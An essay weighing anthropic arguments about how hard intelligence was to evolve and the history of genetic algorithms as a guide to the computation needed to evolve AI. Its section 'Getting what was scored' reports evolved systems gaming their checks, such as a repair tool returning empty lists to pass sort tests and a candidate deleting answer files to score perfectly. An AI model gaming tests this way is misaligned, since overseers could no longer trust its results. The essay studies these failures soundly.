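Shulman, in *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, contrasts intelligence with sonar. A civilisation can arise on a planet where no animal has sonar, so finding sonar in Earth's bats and dolphins is fair evidence that it isn't absurdly hard to evolve. Someone who thought it equally likely that sonar evolves on 1% of planets with civilisations or on all of them should, after finding it here, think the second possibility 100 times as likely as the first. Finding intelligence here has no such effect, because every civilisation finds intelligence on its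 own planet, however rarely it evolves.

### Two rules for reasoning about observers

Philosophers disagree about how to handle this kind of evidence, and Shulman and Bostrom compare two rules. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), observers should reason as if they were randomly selected from all the observers in their reference class, the group they count themselves among, such as all evolved intelligent beings. Under the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA), observers should, other things being equal, treat their own existence as a reason to favour hypotheses on which many observers exist over those on which few do. People who accept SIA usually combine it with SSA.

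Imagine a universe with a billion suitable planets, where every civilisation has the same number of people. Before considering their own existence, its inhabitants think it equally likely that intelligence arises on every suitable planet or on one in a million.

| | Every planet | One planet in a million |
|---|---|---|
| Probability beforehand | 50% | 50% |
| Civilisations in the universe | 1,000,000,000 | 1,000 |
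| Civilisations that find intelligence evolved on their planet | 100% | 100% |
| Probability afterwards, using SSA | 50% | 50% |
| Probability afterwards, using SIA | 99.9999% | 0.0001% |

If the universe is large enough for some civilisation to arise on both hypotheses, someone who uses SSA learns nothing, because the observation is equally typical either way. Someone who uses SIA multiplies each hypothesis's probability by the number of observers it predicts, and ends up almost certain that intelligence is easy to evolve. Even someone who initially gave that hypothesis a probability of 1% would end at 99.99%.

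Shulman illustrates the appeal of SIA with a radio show that flips a coin. If it lands heads, the show phones one random number from the directory, and if it lands tails, it phones 100. If the show phones you, you should think tails much more likely than heads. Under SIA, your existence is evidence in the same way as the call. A critic can reply that the people in the directory exist whether or not the show phones them, whereas the people who were born were not chosen from a group that already existed.

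The usual objection to SIA is that it is too strong. According to Shulman and Bostrom, even if all the other evidence made Hard Intelligence a trillion trillion times as probable as the alternative, someone who accepts SIA should still bet ten billion dollars against a cent that Hard Intelligence is false. It is odd to be so confident about biology without examining any biological evidence. Anyone who accepts SIA and gives a nonzero probability to a universe with infinitely many people like them must also become certain that they live in one.

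If intelligence arose quickly and reliably, most civilisations would live on planets younger than Earth, and some might have colonised the galaxy before people evolved. Given what we observe, SIA therefore favours the view that intelligence evolves fairly reliably but slowly. People who reject SIA need evidence that would look different if intelligence had evolved on Earth by luck.

### Intelligence outside our own ancestry

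Our existence guarantees that our own ancestors evolved whatever intelligence requires, but it doesn't guarantee that any other branch of life would produce clever animals. Biologists use the term convergent evolution for the independent appearance of a similar trait in separate branches. Shulman and Bostrom give these examples:

| Animals | Last common ancestor with people | Abilities |
|---|---|---|
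| Octopuses | At least 560 million years ago | Memory, visual communication, tool use |
| Crows and ravens | About 300 million years ago | Making tools, deceiving rivals to protect stores of food |
| Elephants | About 100 million years ago | Tool use, a sense of number, recognising themselves in mirrors |

A crow named Betty, without training, bent a straight wire into a hook and used it to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. The octopus is better evidence that the evolution of intelligence was repeatable, because the ancestor it shares with us was a tiny wormlike creature with an extremely primitive nervous system. Nearly everything that makes an octopus clever must have evolved separately from what makes people clever. Crows and elephants descend from an ancestor that already had a vertebrate brain, so they show only that the later stages were repeatable.

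These cases are evidence that evolving a crow's nervous system from a worm's did not take enormous luck. They are weaker evidence about human-level intelligence, since an octopus's kind of cleverness may not lead to it. Shulman and Bostrom compare this with chess programs, which beat people at chess by methods that programmers can't easily adapt to anything else.

All these animals also inherited neurons from a common ancestor, and Shulman and Bostrom count nervous systems among the features that evolved only once. Some less visible feature of that ancestor may have been just as necessary and lucky. An engineer can start with artificial neurons, but these are simplified copies and could lack whatever made the originals useful.

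No other animal on Earth has independently evolved human-level intelligence. This is weak evidence about whether the last stage of that evolution was easy or hard, because the first species to get there may prevent others from doing so by taking over their habitats or driving them to extinction. Most civilisations would then find themselves alone on their planets even if the last stage was easy.

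According to Shulman, this leaves three main possibilities. Human-level intelligence may evolve fairly easily from a worm. There may be a very unlikely step between crows or chimpanzees and people. Or the worm may, by luck, have had a kind of nervous system that could evolve into a human brain. In that case, an engineer starting from a different arrangement of neurons might evolve the equivalent of an insect and get no further.

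### Carter's hard steps

In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter noticed that people appeared about halfway through the Sun's expected life of ten billion years. He saw no reason why the typical time needed to evolve intelligence should be close to the lifetime of a star. It could be millions of years or trillions. If it were much shorter than the Sun's life, people should have appeared when Earth was much younger. Carter concluded that it was probably much longer, that most planets run out of time before intelligence evolves, and that it evolved early on Earth by luck.

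He suggested that the luck was concentrated in a few hard steps. His later paper, *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007), defines these as essential steps that were "against the odds within the allowed time". One of his examples is the origin of sexual recombination, which greatly speeds up evolution in large populations.

*Is the Strong Anthropic Principle Too Weak?* sets out the mathematics. If a step takes α years on average, the chance that it happens within t years is 1 − e^(−t/α), which is close to t/α when α is much larger than t. For n independent steps, the chance that all of them happen is the product:

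$$P(t) \approx \frac{t}{\alpha_1}\times\frac{t}{\alpha_2}\times\cdots\times\frac{t}{\alpha_n}$$

The paper objects that the steps had to happen in a particular order, which makes success less likely than this. But that correction and all the values of α cancel out when one compares early successes with late ones. Among planets that succeed within a habitable period of t₀ years, the fraction that succeed by time t is (t/t₀)^n.

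If Earth became habitable 4.4 billion years ago and has 1.1 billion years left, people arrived 80% of the way through a 5.5-billion-year period. On planets where intelligence evolves, the average time left over is t₀/(n + 1).

| Hard steps | Successful planets that succeed as early as Earth | Average time left over |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 2.8 billion years |
| 2 | 64% | 1.8 billion years |
| 4 | 41% | 1.1 billion years |
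| 7 | 21% | 0.7 billion years |
| 20 | 1% | 0.3 billion years |
| 100 | one in 5 billion | 0.05 billion years |

Four hard steps fit best and seven are quite possible, but a hundred are not. Carter used the same reasoning but estimated only one or two, because he thought Earth had five billion years left.

We can't tell how hard each evolutionary step was from when it happened. Shulman and Bostrom use an example from the economist Robin Hanson, in which a person has one hour to open several locks by trial and error, and we hear only about the successes. One lock takes ten hours on average and another takes a million years. In the successful attempts, both locks took about the same time to open, because each had to open within the hour. A few hard steps are therefore enough to make intelligence arbitrarily rare.

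Under the model, timing is good evidence against a series of lucky events among the apes but poor evidence against one among early animals. If there were five hard steps and the last was the appearance of people, the other four were equally likely to fall at any time in the previous 4.4 billion years. The chance that at least one of them fell in the six million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees is about 0.5%. For the roughly 70 million years since the first primates, it is about 6%, which fits Shulman's judgment that there has probably been no more than one hard step in that time. For the 600 million years since the first neurons, it is 44%.

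Ege Erdil went further in *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor*, arguing that apes evolved into people too quickly for this to have been a hard step, since hard steps should typically be hundreds of millions of years apart. This assumes that the step became possible only when apes appeared. If monkeys, crows or some extinct animal could have taken it just as well, it had been possible for much longer before it happened, and it could still have been a hard step.

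The model also leaves out dead ends. Suppose nervous systems evolve quickly on most planets, but the first design fills every niche and usually can't be extended to human-level intelligence. Most planets would get stuck, and the few that escaped would have histories with the same timing as ours. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that the model can't detect this. They add that engineers might run into similar dead ends, though people can escape them more easily.

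### Oxygen as an alternative to luck

Carter rejected the idea that intelligence normally evolves quickly because he found it hard to think of anything that would have delayed it on Earth. Geologists can suggest several possible causes. In *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025), Mills, Macalady and colleagues argue that Earth's environment caused the delay, mainly because oxygen took so long to build up.

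They begin with five popular candidates for hard steps: the origins of life, of oxygen-releasing photosynthesis, of complex cells with a nucleus, of multicellular animals and of *Homo sapiens*. The gaps between them average 0.84 billion years, and the longest is only two or three times the shortest. This is roughly the even spacing that the hard-steps model predicts, and they accept that it makes the model plausible. But they argue that neither the spacing nor the apparent uniqueness of the steps requires luck.

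An evolutionary step can look unique because the evidence for other cases has disappeared. Plants and algae descend from cells that captured photosynthetic bacteria more than a billion years ago, and biologists long believed this had happened only once. Then they found that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had done much the same thing 90 to 140 million years ago. It has only three known photosynthetic species, compared with more than 500,000 species of land plants. If *Paulinella* had lived and died out a billion years ago, nobody would know about the second case.

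An evolutionary step can also prevent the same step from happening again. The first organisms to release oxygen may have outcompeted any others that were beginning to evolve the same ability. The oxygen also destroyed the chemical conditions in which life began. Modern humans may similarly have driven the Neanderthals extinct, though researchers still debate this.

The atmosphere held almost no oxygen for the first half of Earth's history. People need at least 53 to 59% of today's level to live somewhere permanently, and open-air fires need about 88%. The atmosphere reached these levels reliably only 400 to 420 million years ago, so Mills and colleagues conclude that Earth has been fit for people for about 9% of its history, which would explain why people appeared so late.

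If Mills and colleagues are right, we lose Carter's reason for thinking that intelligence takes longer to evolve than most planets have. Intelligence could still be hard to evolve, because a great deal of luck may have been needed before or after the long wait for oxygen, and they say clearly that they have not falsified the hard-steps model. Their argument also requires that the rise of oxygen was likely. If most planets with photosynthesis never accumulate enough oxygen, intelligence is still improbable, but for geological rather than biological reasons.

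The delay does strengthen the case against many hard steps late in our history. Suppose some steps could begin only once oxygen approached its modern level 400 million years ago, and that 1.1 billion years remain. People then arrived 27% of the way through the available time. If there were one such hard step, 27% of planets that produce intelligent life would do so as early as Earth did. With two steps, 7% would, and with three, 2%. Shulman and Bostrom noted in 2012 that built-in waiting times generally tighten the limit on the number of hard steps. Evidence about late steps is more useful to an engineer than a verdict on the origin of life, because nobody has to evolve cells or an atmosphere inside a computer.

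The spaceflight website Centauri Dreams responded to the paper by calling the origin of life an obvious hard step and pointing out that the fact that it happened on Earth doesn't show how likely it was. The site suggested that firm conclusions will have to wait until we find a second, independent origin of life, perhaps on Mars or inside an icy moon. Mills and colleagues propose a similar test using the atmospheres of planets around other stars. If oxygen-rich atmospheres turn out to be common, neither photosynthesis nor the build-up of oxygen can have needed much luck, though this wouldn't show whether the evolution of brains did.

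### What luck would add to the cost of a rerun

If one run of evolution succeeds with probability p, an engineer needs 1/p runs on average. If intelligence arose on one planet in a million, Cotra's estimate of 10^41 FLOP would become 10^47. Erdil worried that this could undermine any upper limit on the computation needed, because the selection effect means we can't tell how small p is.

One reader of his post, whom Ahuja and Schmidt identify as John Schulman, replied that simulating many planets and keeping the winner is much less efficient than running one planet for longer. This follows from the hard-steps model, in which the chance of completing n steps grows as the nth power of the time available. With ten steps, doubling the time multiplies the chance by about a thousand.

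Erdil then quantified this using Hanson's model of "grabby" civilisations, meaning ones that spread until others can see them. Because we see none nearby, he estimated the chance that a planet produces one at about 10^-20. Simulating 10^20 planets would raise Cotra's figure to 10^61 FLOP. But with ten hard steps, a run 100 times as long is 100^10, or 10^20, times as likely to succeed, so a single run of 10^43 FLOP would have a roughly even chance of success. In general, accounting for luck adds about 20/n orders of magnitude, where n is the number of hard steps. This comes to 1.7 for twelve steps, 3.3 for six, 6.7 for three and 20 for one.

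Ahuja and Schmidt report that the resulting adjustment adds between zero and six orders of magnitude, for a total of 10^41 to 10^47 FLOP. The low end comes from Erdil's suggestion that every ability relevant to general intelligence appeared within the last ten million years. That would be too short a period for several hard steps, which should be some 300 million years apart. This would help an engineer who already had a simulated ape, but Cotra's total starts from the first neurons, so it also has to cover the earlier stages.

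The top of the range isn't a firm limit either. Ahuja and Schmidt warn that the numbers depend heavily on Hanson's model, and Erdil's formula works best when all the steps are about equally hard. Ten steps with a 1% chance each have a combined chance of 10^-20, and a run 100 times as long would make each step likely. Nine steps with a 10% chance each and one with a chance of 10^-11 also have a combined chance of 10^-20, but the run would have to be about 10^11 times as long. We can't use the fossil record to tell these cases apart, because hard steps take similar times on successful planets however hard they are.

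Two considerations could reduce the computation needed. In the replies to *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor*, Erdil notes that all the luck may have been in an early step, such as the origin of life, which an engineer skips. An engineer could also save a copy of the simulated world after each hard step and repeat only the stage that failed. Ten stages with a 1% chance each would then need about a thousand attempts at single stages instead of 10^20 complete histories, and many of those attempts could run in parallel. But the engineer would have to recognise a hard step when it happened. That might be possible for tool use, but a nervous system that can eventually evolve into a human brain may at first look no different from one that can't.

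Shulman and Bostrom conclude that observation selection effects "do not cripple" the assumption that intelligence was not very hard to evolve. The self-indication assumption strongly supports this view. Under the self-sampling assumption, they find the evidence mixed, with perhaps moderate support. The evidence counts against extreme difficulty after the first nervous systems, but Carter's reasoning also counts against intelligence being very easy to evolve. They give more weight to the period after the first nervous systems because they expect the problems of designing AI to be more like those of evolving brains than those of evolving cells.

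## What genetic algorithms have produced since the 1950s

We can't tell from one planet how much luck evolution needed, but researchers have run artificial selection on computers since 1953 and can repeat those runs as often as they like. Taylor, Dorin and Korb (2015) report in *Digital Genesis* that people may have had the idea independently as many as ten times in the 1940s and 1950s. Turing taught a "child machine" a few things, but he thought his teaching method was too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success.

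### Numbers, programs and predictors

The mathematician Nils Barricelli ran the first substantial experiments on the computer at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. He used a row of cells, each empty or holding a whole number. Chess Programming Wiki's *Nils Barricelli* gives the rule for a row of 512 cells. The program copied a 3, for example, into the cell three places along. If that cell already held a number, such as 5, the program also copied the 3 into the cell five places from its original position. A number therefore multiplied only when it was copied into an occupied cell, and otherwise it just moved. When two numbers landed in the same cell, a mutation rule determined what went there.

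Barricelli used no fitness function. A pattern lasted as long as its numbers kept producing copies. According to the Institute for Advanced Study's *Nils A. Barricelli*, species, parasites and predators arose without anyone programming them, and dominant species stayed the same for many generations before new ones suddenly replaced them. Barricelli described the 1953 runs in *Numerical Examples of Evolutionary Processes*, which appeared in Italian in 1954 and in English in 2026. He concluded that survival of the fittest was not enough to start a process like biological evolution, even among things that reproduce and mutate. He thought such a process also needed symbiosis, which his copying rule required.

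He later had the patterns compete at a simple game called Tac Tix. When two of them were about to reproduce into the same space, the program decoded each one into a strategy for the game, and the winner reproduced. Over 2,300 generations, play improved by a small but significant amount. A parasite that never played well also spread, depending on its host to win games.

In *A Learning Machine* (1958), Richard Friedberg, a medical student, tried to make a computer write its own programs. He simulated a simple computer called Herman, whose programs had 64 instructions of 14 bits each. A learning procedure tried many programs and, for each place in the program, favoured the instruction that was most often there when the result was right. Each program passed or failed on tiny tasks involving one or two bits. Because Friedberg improved a single program, his method was a forerunner of evolutionary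 algorithms rather than one of them.

The machine made several hundred thousand errors before its first success on one of the simplest tasks Friedberg could think of. A task that combined two of that difficulty, both of which had to be solved together, would take several hundred thousand times as long, perhaps a million hours of computing. Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, wrote in *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* (1961) that the machine had taken about a thousand times longer than pure chance would have. Whether an instruction is useful depends on the other 63, so counting how often it accompanied a success revealed little about its usefulness. Friedberg told The Harvard Crimson, in *Friedberg Finds Computer Shows Ability to 'Learn'*, that he was as far from his goal as the person who first saw paper stick to a comb was from inventing radio.

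Fogel, Owens and Walsh proposed simulated evolution as a route to artificial intelligence in *Intelligent decision-making through a simulation of evolution* (1965). They thought intelligent behaviour required predicting one's surroundings, so they evolved finite-state machines that predicted the next symbol in a sequence. The program mutated a machine's table, ran parent and offspring on the symbols seen so far, and kept the one with the better score. They expanded the work into a book in 1966.

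One of their sequences recorded which whole numbers are prime. This was a poor test of understanding because primes are rare. A machine with a single state that always outputs "not prime" is right for about 83% of the first thousand numbers.

Critics saw the method as the kind of trial and error that had already failed for Friedberg. They also objected, with good reason, that a finite-state machine can remember only which state it is in, so it can't check whether brackets match if they may be nested to any depth. Prediction was a better choice of task than it looked, since developers now train language models to predict the next piece of a text. But those models have billions of adjustable numbers and learn by gradient descent. Decades after the original work, Fogel, Angeline and Fogel were still testing improved mutation methods on two simple prediction problems.

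### Evolution in a wind tunnel

In 1964 Ingo Rechenberg and Hans-Paul Schwefel, the engineers in Berlin who developed the evolution strategy, had more success with a less ambitious experiment. They put a row of six flat strips joined by five hinges into a wind tunnel. Each hinge had 51 possible settings, so there were about 345 million shapes. They changed the settings at random, measured the drag, and kept the new shape if the drag was lower. After a few hundred trials the strips, which had started in a zigzag, formed a flat plate, which the engineers already knew was the best shape.

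Schwefel then used the method on a problem whose answer nobody knew. He built a nozzle for a mixture of steam and hot water out of stacked, interchangeable metal rings, and chose at random which ones to swap, add or remove. The nozzle's efficiency rose from about 55% to nearly 80%, and its final shape had an unexpected series of bulges.

These runs needed no simulation, because each design was tested in real air or steam. The landscapes were also fairly smooth, since turning a hinge by a few degrees changes the drag only a little. Rechenberg worked out how large the random changes should be on such landscapes. They should grow if more than about one in five is an improvement, and shrink if fewer are.

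### Holland's explanation of crossover

John Holland made crossover central to the genetic algorithm. Fogel's group and the Berlin engineers had not relied on it at first. Holland's *Adaptation in Natural and Artificial Systems* (1975) described mathematically how selection affects pieces of a string.

Holland's unit is the schema, a template in which some positions are fixed and an asterisk marks the rest. The schema 11\*\*\*\*\*\* covers every string of eight bits that begins with two ones. Each string of eight bits fits 256 schemata, so scoring one string gives a little information about all of them. With crossover at one point, the schema theorem says that the expected number of strings fitting a schema H in the next generation is at least:

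$$m(H)\times\frac{f(H)}{\bar f}\times\left[1-p_c\,\frac{d(H)}{L-1}\right]\times(1-p_m)^{o(H)}$$

Here m(H) is the number of strings that currently fit the schema, f(H) is their average fitness, and f̄ is the average fitness of the whole population. The bracketed term accounts for crossover, which happens with probability p_c and may break up the schema. The chance of a break depends on d(H), the distance between the schema's first and last fixed positions, and on L, the length of the string. The last factor is the probability that mutation, at a rate of p_m per bit, changes none of the o(H) fixed positions.

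In the four-string population from Mitchell's worked example, only string B (11101110) fits the schema 11\*\*\*\*\*\*. B has a fitness of 6 and the average is 3, so selection alone would give two copies. Crossover can cut the string in seven places, only one of which separates the schema's two fixed bits. With a crossover probability of 0.7, crossover destroys at most 10% of the copies, leaving at least about 1.8. B is also the only string that fits 1\*\*\*\*\*1\*, but six of the seven cuts separate that schema's fixed bits, so the minimum falls to 0.8 copies.

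Short schemata with above-average fitness should therefore multiply. Holland's followers inferred that a genetic algorithm works by finding short, useful pieces and combining them through crossover into better and better strings. They called this the building-block hypothesis.

The theorem doesn't prove the hypothesis. The formula counts only the damage crossover does, so the guarantee would be highest with no crossover. The formula also covers only one generation, after which the average fitness of the strings that fit a schema may be quite different. And it holds for every fitness function, including one that rewards only a single string, so it can't explain why genetic algorithms do well on some problems and badly on others.

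Mitchell, Holland and the computer scientist Stephanie Forrest tested the hypothesis on a problem designed to suit it, called the Royal Road. Each string had 64 bits, divided into eight blocks of eight. A block of all ones scored eight points, and an incomplete block scored nothing. They expected a genetic algorithm to find complete blocks in different strings and combine them in one string.

Over 200 runs, the genetic algorithm needed an average of 61,334 evaluations to find the string of all ones. A much simpler program, with no population or crossover, needed 6,179. It flipped one random bit at a time and kept the result unless the score fell.

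Forrest and Mitchell traced the trouble to hitchhiking. When a string with a newly completed block spreads through the population, the zeros elsewhere on that string spread with it and may displace nearly complete blocks on other strings. A program that tried random strings and could save each complete block separately would need only about 700 evaluations (256 × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/8)). Combining blocks can therefore save many evaluations, but the ordinary genetic algorithm lost more to hitchhiking than it saved. MacKay's calculation that sex greatly speeds up evolution assumes that reshuffling breaks up these associations between good blocks and zeros in every generation.

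### Sorting networks, creatures and a circuit

By 1990 parallel computers had made much larger runs possible. In *Co-evolving Parasites Improve Simulated Evolution as an Optimization Procedure*, Hillis (1990) evolved sorting networks, which sort numbers by a fixed sequence of steps. Each step compares the numbers in two given positions and swaps them if they are out of order. People had been competing since 1962 to sort 16 numbers in fewer steps, and by 1969 they had cut the record from 65 to 60.

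Hillis gave each candidate 15 pairs of chromosomes that encoded between 60 and 120 steps. A candidate's fitness was the percentage of test sequences that its network sorted correctly. He ran 65,536 candidates for up to 5,000 generations, or as many as 330 million evaluations. The best network had 65 steps, no better than the 1962 method.

Most tests had become too easy to distinguish one good network from another, and the population tended to get stuck after a few hundred generations. Hillis therefore evolved the tests too. Each "parasite" was a group of 10 to 20 test sequences and scored a point for each sequence that the network at its location failed to sort. If a flawed design became common, tests that exposed the flaw also spread. The runs no longer got stuck, even after tens of thousands of generations, and the best network took 61 steps.

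The best sorting network that Hillis evolved used one more step than the human record, even though he started every candidate with the 32 steps that begin most of the best networks known. Later researchers used evolution to beat human records for larger networks, but they first used the symmetry of the problem to divide it into easier parts.

Genetic algorithms have also evolved behaviour. *The Genesys System* describes simulated ants that evolved to follow a broken, winding trail. Each ant's genotype encoded either a finite-state machine or a neural network. The simulation ran on a computer with 16,000 processors and started from random candidates. After 100 to 200 generations, a large fraction of the ants followed the trail almost perfectly.

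In *Evolving Virtual Creatures*, Sims (1994) evolved the bodies and brains of simulated creatures together. The genotype was a branching plan that described blocks, the joints between them and a small network of simple units to control the joints. Because a plan could use the same part repeatedly, one mutation could lengthen every leg. Separate runs rewarded swimming, walking, jumping or following a light, and in other runs pairs of creatures competed for a cube. A run of about 100 generations with a population of 300 took around three hours on a parallel computer. Some creatures swam like snakes or paddled with flippers, although Sims had specified neither.

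The results are striking given that they took only about 30,000 tests. They depended on rare hardware at first, but *Recent Developments in the Evolution of Morphologies* describes how several groups soon reproduced them, and in some cases extended them, on ordinary PCs. Faster computers made it easier to evolve the creatures, but the creatures' abilities remained far below an insect's.

In 1996 Adrian Thompson evolved a physical circuit on a chip whose connections a computer could rewrite. A genotype of 1,800 bits configured 100 cells of the chip, and a circuit scored well if its output differed clearly between a high tone and a low one. Thompson used 50 candidates and no simulator. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) reports that evolving a circuit that separated the tones perfectly took 5,000 generations.

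Some cells in Thompson's circuit had no connection to the rest, but the circuit worked less well when he switched them off. They were apparently affecting the others through electromagnetic coupling. The circuit also relied on quirks of that particular chip and worked only at the temperature of the laboratory. A human designer probably wouldn't have found this design, and an ordinary circuit simulator wouldn't have allowed it. This makes it hard to save computation by simplifying the simulated world, because selection uses whatever physics is available and nobody knows in advance which parts will matter.

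### Results that compete with human work

At the end of the 1990s, David Fogel, whose father Lawrence had evolved the predictors, and Kumar Chellapilla evolved a program to play checkers (draughts). The genotype was a list of about 5,000 weights for a neural network that judged positions. Each generation had 30 players. A player earned one point for a win and lost two for a defeat, and selection used only its total over several games. After 840 generations, which took six months on a desktop computer, the best player played on a website and earned a higher rating than 99% of the site's users.

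Fogel and Chellapilla's checkers network played like a strong amateur, well below Chinook, a program that had already won a world title using expert knowledge and stored endgames. The two researchers gave their network the rules, the piece count and a standard method of looking several moves ahead. It still learned to judge positions without human advice, and from very little feedback.

John Koza made the most systematic case for the method by counting results he called human-competitive. A result qualified if it met a standard that people's work has to meet, such as matching a patented invention or winning a contest against human players. By 2010 he had counted 76 such results from genetic programming, many of them electrical circuits. Each circuit's genotype was a tree of instructions for adding components to a simple starting circuit, and a standard simulator measured how closely the finished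 circuit behaved as required. One of the evolved circuits was a ladder-shaped filter that George Campbell had patented in 1917.

Koza's group also wanted new inventions. Yampolskiy (2018), in *Why We Do Not Evolve Software?*, quotes Koza's account of a run that produced two patentable ones. The run took 28.8 days on a cluster of 1,000 computers, more than eight times as long as the group's average run. Koza reported that the results had become more intricate as the available computing power increased, and he expected this to continue.

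In March 2006, the three small satellites of NASA's ST5 mission carried an evolved antenna design into space. The antenna looked like a bent paper clip. The genotype was a set of commands for drawing one arm, such as "go forward this far" and "turn by this angle", and the program copied the arm four times around a centre. A simulator scored how evenly the antenna sent its signal in the required directions. When NASA changed the planned orbit, the team altered the fitness function and had a new design in about a month. In tests, a pair of evolved antennas was 93% efficient, compared with 38% for a conventional pair.

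In circuits and antennas, good designs are hard to find, but a simulator can check one quickly and accurately. Engineers had spent decades making these simulators reliable for purposes unrelated to evolution. Nobody has an equivalent simulator for scoring intelligence.

### Getting what was scored

A bad fitness function does more harm when the search works better. Lehman and colleagues collected cases in which selection satisfied the fitness function without producing what the programmer wanted. In Sims's early runs, for example, he scored creatures by their average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. Selection produced tall, rigid creatures that fell over, some of which somersaulted to travel further. To prevent this, he had to let each creature settle before measuring its speed.

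Changing the score once doesn't always fix the problem. Peter Krcah wanted creatures that jumped, so he scored each one by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached. Some runs produced motionless towers. He then scored how far off the ground the block that started lowest rose, and got a creature with a heavy head on top of a long pole. It kicked its foot up and fell head first, which lifted that block high in the air.

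Program repair has produced similar failures. GenProg, a system that evolves corrections to faulty programs, had to fix a program that sometimes sorted lists wrongly. The tests checked only that the output was in order, and GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list. In another experiment, the score depended on how closely a program's output matched files containing the right answers. One candidate deleted the files, and the scoring program then gave every candidate a perfect score.

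Simulators have loopholes too. Robert Feldt evolved controllers to brake aircraft landing on a ship, and almost at once got near-perfect scores. The controllers applied forces so large that the computer could not store the number and recorded it as zero, which the simulator treated as a gentle stop. An evolved set of lenses beat the best known designs by a factor of two, but one lens was more than 20 metres thick.

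The case most relevant to intelligence comes from an experiment by Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune on how learning evolves. They rewarded simulated animals for learning which objects were food and which were poison, and changed which were which in every generation so that no animal could inherit the answers. Some animals scored very well while ignoring almost everything they sensed. The program alternated food and poison, so an animal needed only to do the opposite of whatever had last earned a reward. The researchers fixed this by randomising the order. A richer test of general intelligence would have many more exploitable patterns like this, and its designers would have to notice them.

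Lehman and colleagues chose their 32 stories from 90 submissions because they were good stories, so the collection can't show how often fitness functions fail. The contributors do think such failures are probably the most common way evolution surprises the people who use it. They also describe welcome surprises. In one, researchers searched for every way a six-footed robot could use its feet, including not using them at all, and the search produced a robot that turned over and walked on its elbows.

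In nearly all of these cases, someone spotted the cheat by looking at the result, which was possible because the task was simple. People can see that a creature is falling rather than walking. It would be much harder to see that an evolved mind nobody understands had passed a reasoning test without reasoning.

### Programs that stay small

Koza's book title promised the programming of computers "by means of natural selection", and this is where the results have disappointed most. Yampolskiy looked for software that would take an experienced programmer at least an hour to write and that someone had evolved from scratch without human help. He found none as of 2018. (Programs evolved with language models are a different case, because the model already knows a great deal about code.)

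Researchers inside the field had reached similar conclusions. In passages Yampolskiy quotes, John Woodward and Ruibin Bai reviewed the literature in 2009 and found mostly toy problems that take a few lines of code to solve by hand. They found no evolved program with loops nested more than two deep. When David White and colleagues surveyed people who work on genetic programming, some complained that the standard test problems were too easy, misleading or twenty years out of date.

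Yampolskiy cites a 2017 system called AI Programmer as an example of results falling short of claims. Its developers said it could generate complete software programs. The system took 5,700 generations to produce a program that printed "hi", and the code contained leftover characters with unmatched brackets. A program that printed "I love all humans" took 6,057,200 generations.

The search got useful guidance from partly correct output, so his suggestion that "Brute Forcing Strings" would have been a fairer title goes too far. The longer message has 17 characters and the shorter one has two. With only 26 letters and a space to choose from, blind guessing would take 27^15 (about 3 × 10^21) times as long to find the longer one. The search took about a thousand times as long, which was still far too slow to be a practical way of writing software.

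Programs are hard to evolve because most don't degrade gradually. For example, a loop might start a total at zero and add every whole number from 1 to 100. If a mutation changes the addition to multiplication, the total stays at zero. If it removes the instruction that moves on to the next number, the program never stops. Both programs are one change away from being correct, but their output looks no better than that of random code. By contrast, an antenna wire that is a millimetre too long makes the signal only slightly worse, and selection can use that difference.

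Crossover makes this worse, because a branch that calculates something useful in one program may refer to values that mean something else in another. Two halves of a filter are more likely to work together, since any component with two ends can connect to any other.

Genetic programming also suffers from bloat, in which programs keep growing while their fitness hardly improves. A program may acquire a branch such as (x − x) × y, which always equals zero, and then a larger branch inside that one. One explanation is that useless code protects a program from crossover. If crossover cuts at a random place, a program that is mostly padding will usually lose only padding, and its offspring will still work. Another explanation is that far more long programs than short ones have any given level of fitness, so a random search drifts towards length. Programmers respond by capping program size, which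 excludes the solution if the cap is too low, or by deducting fitness for length, which rewards short programs that do nothing if the penalty is too high.

Programmers usually find these and other settings by trying several versions. Published figures tend to cover only the run that worked, not the computation and thought that went into the others. People also choose problems of a suitable size. Yampolskiy quotes a description of the field in which researchers evolve fan blades rather than engines, and the shapes of wings rather than whole aircraft.

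### Computing power or method

The successful runs have a similar division of labour between the people and the search:

| Run | Candidates tested | What people supplied | What evolution supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hillis's sorting networks | Up to 330 million | The first 32 steps, and a minimum length equal to the record | The remaining steps |
| Sims's creatures | About 30,000 | The physics, the blocks and joints, and plans with repeated parts | Bodies and ways of moving |
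| Thompson's circuit | About 250,000 | The chip, the two tones and the score | The connections between cells |
| Fogel's checkers player | About 25,000 | The rules, looking ahead and the network's layout | The judgment of positions |

In each case people chose the goal and a good encoding, one in which small changes often had small, useful effects. Selection then worked out the details, sometimes better than an expert could. An engineer hoping to evolve a mind with little understanding of how minds work would still need a way to find both the encoding and the goal.

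More computing power might change this. Yampolskiy compares evolutionary algorithms with neural networks, which researchers have studied since 1943. Until about 2010, neural networks performed much worse than brains, in large part because researchers had too little data and computing power.

The runs so far have been tiny. If each of Koza's 1,000 computers performed a billion operations a second, which is generous for the time, his 28.8-day run used about 2.5 × 10^18 FLOP. Grok 4's training run used 200 million times as much, and Cotra's estimate for evolution is 4 × 10^22 times as much. We can't tell from seventy years of such experiments what a run of 10^30 FLOP would produce, let alone one of 10^41.

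But several of the limits came from the method and appeared long before the computing power ran out. A faster computer would only have reached them sooner. Hillis's networks stopped improving after a few hundred generations, and he got them improving again by changing how he tested them. On the Royal Road, a genetic algorithm used ten times as many evaluations as a program only a few lines long.

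Yampolskiy mainly blames a lack of computing power, but he also concludes that working programs are scattered too thinly for a search by small steps. The two explanations are connected because the search method determines how quickly computing time grows with the size of the problem. If each added part makes the search ten times as long, a computer that is a trillion times faster can handle only twelve more parts in the same time. If computing time grows with the square of the number of parts, it can handle a million times as many.

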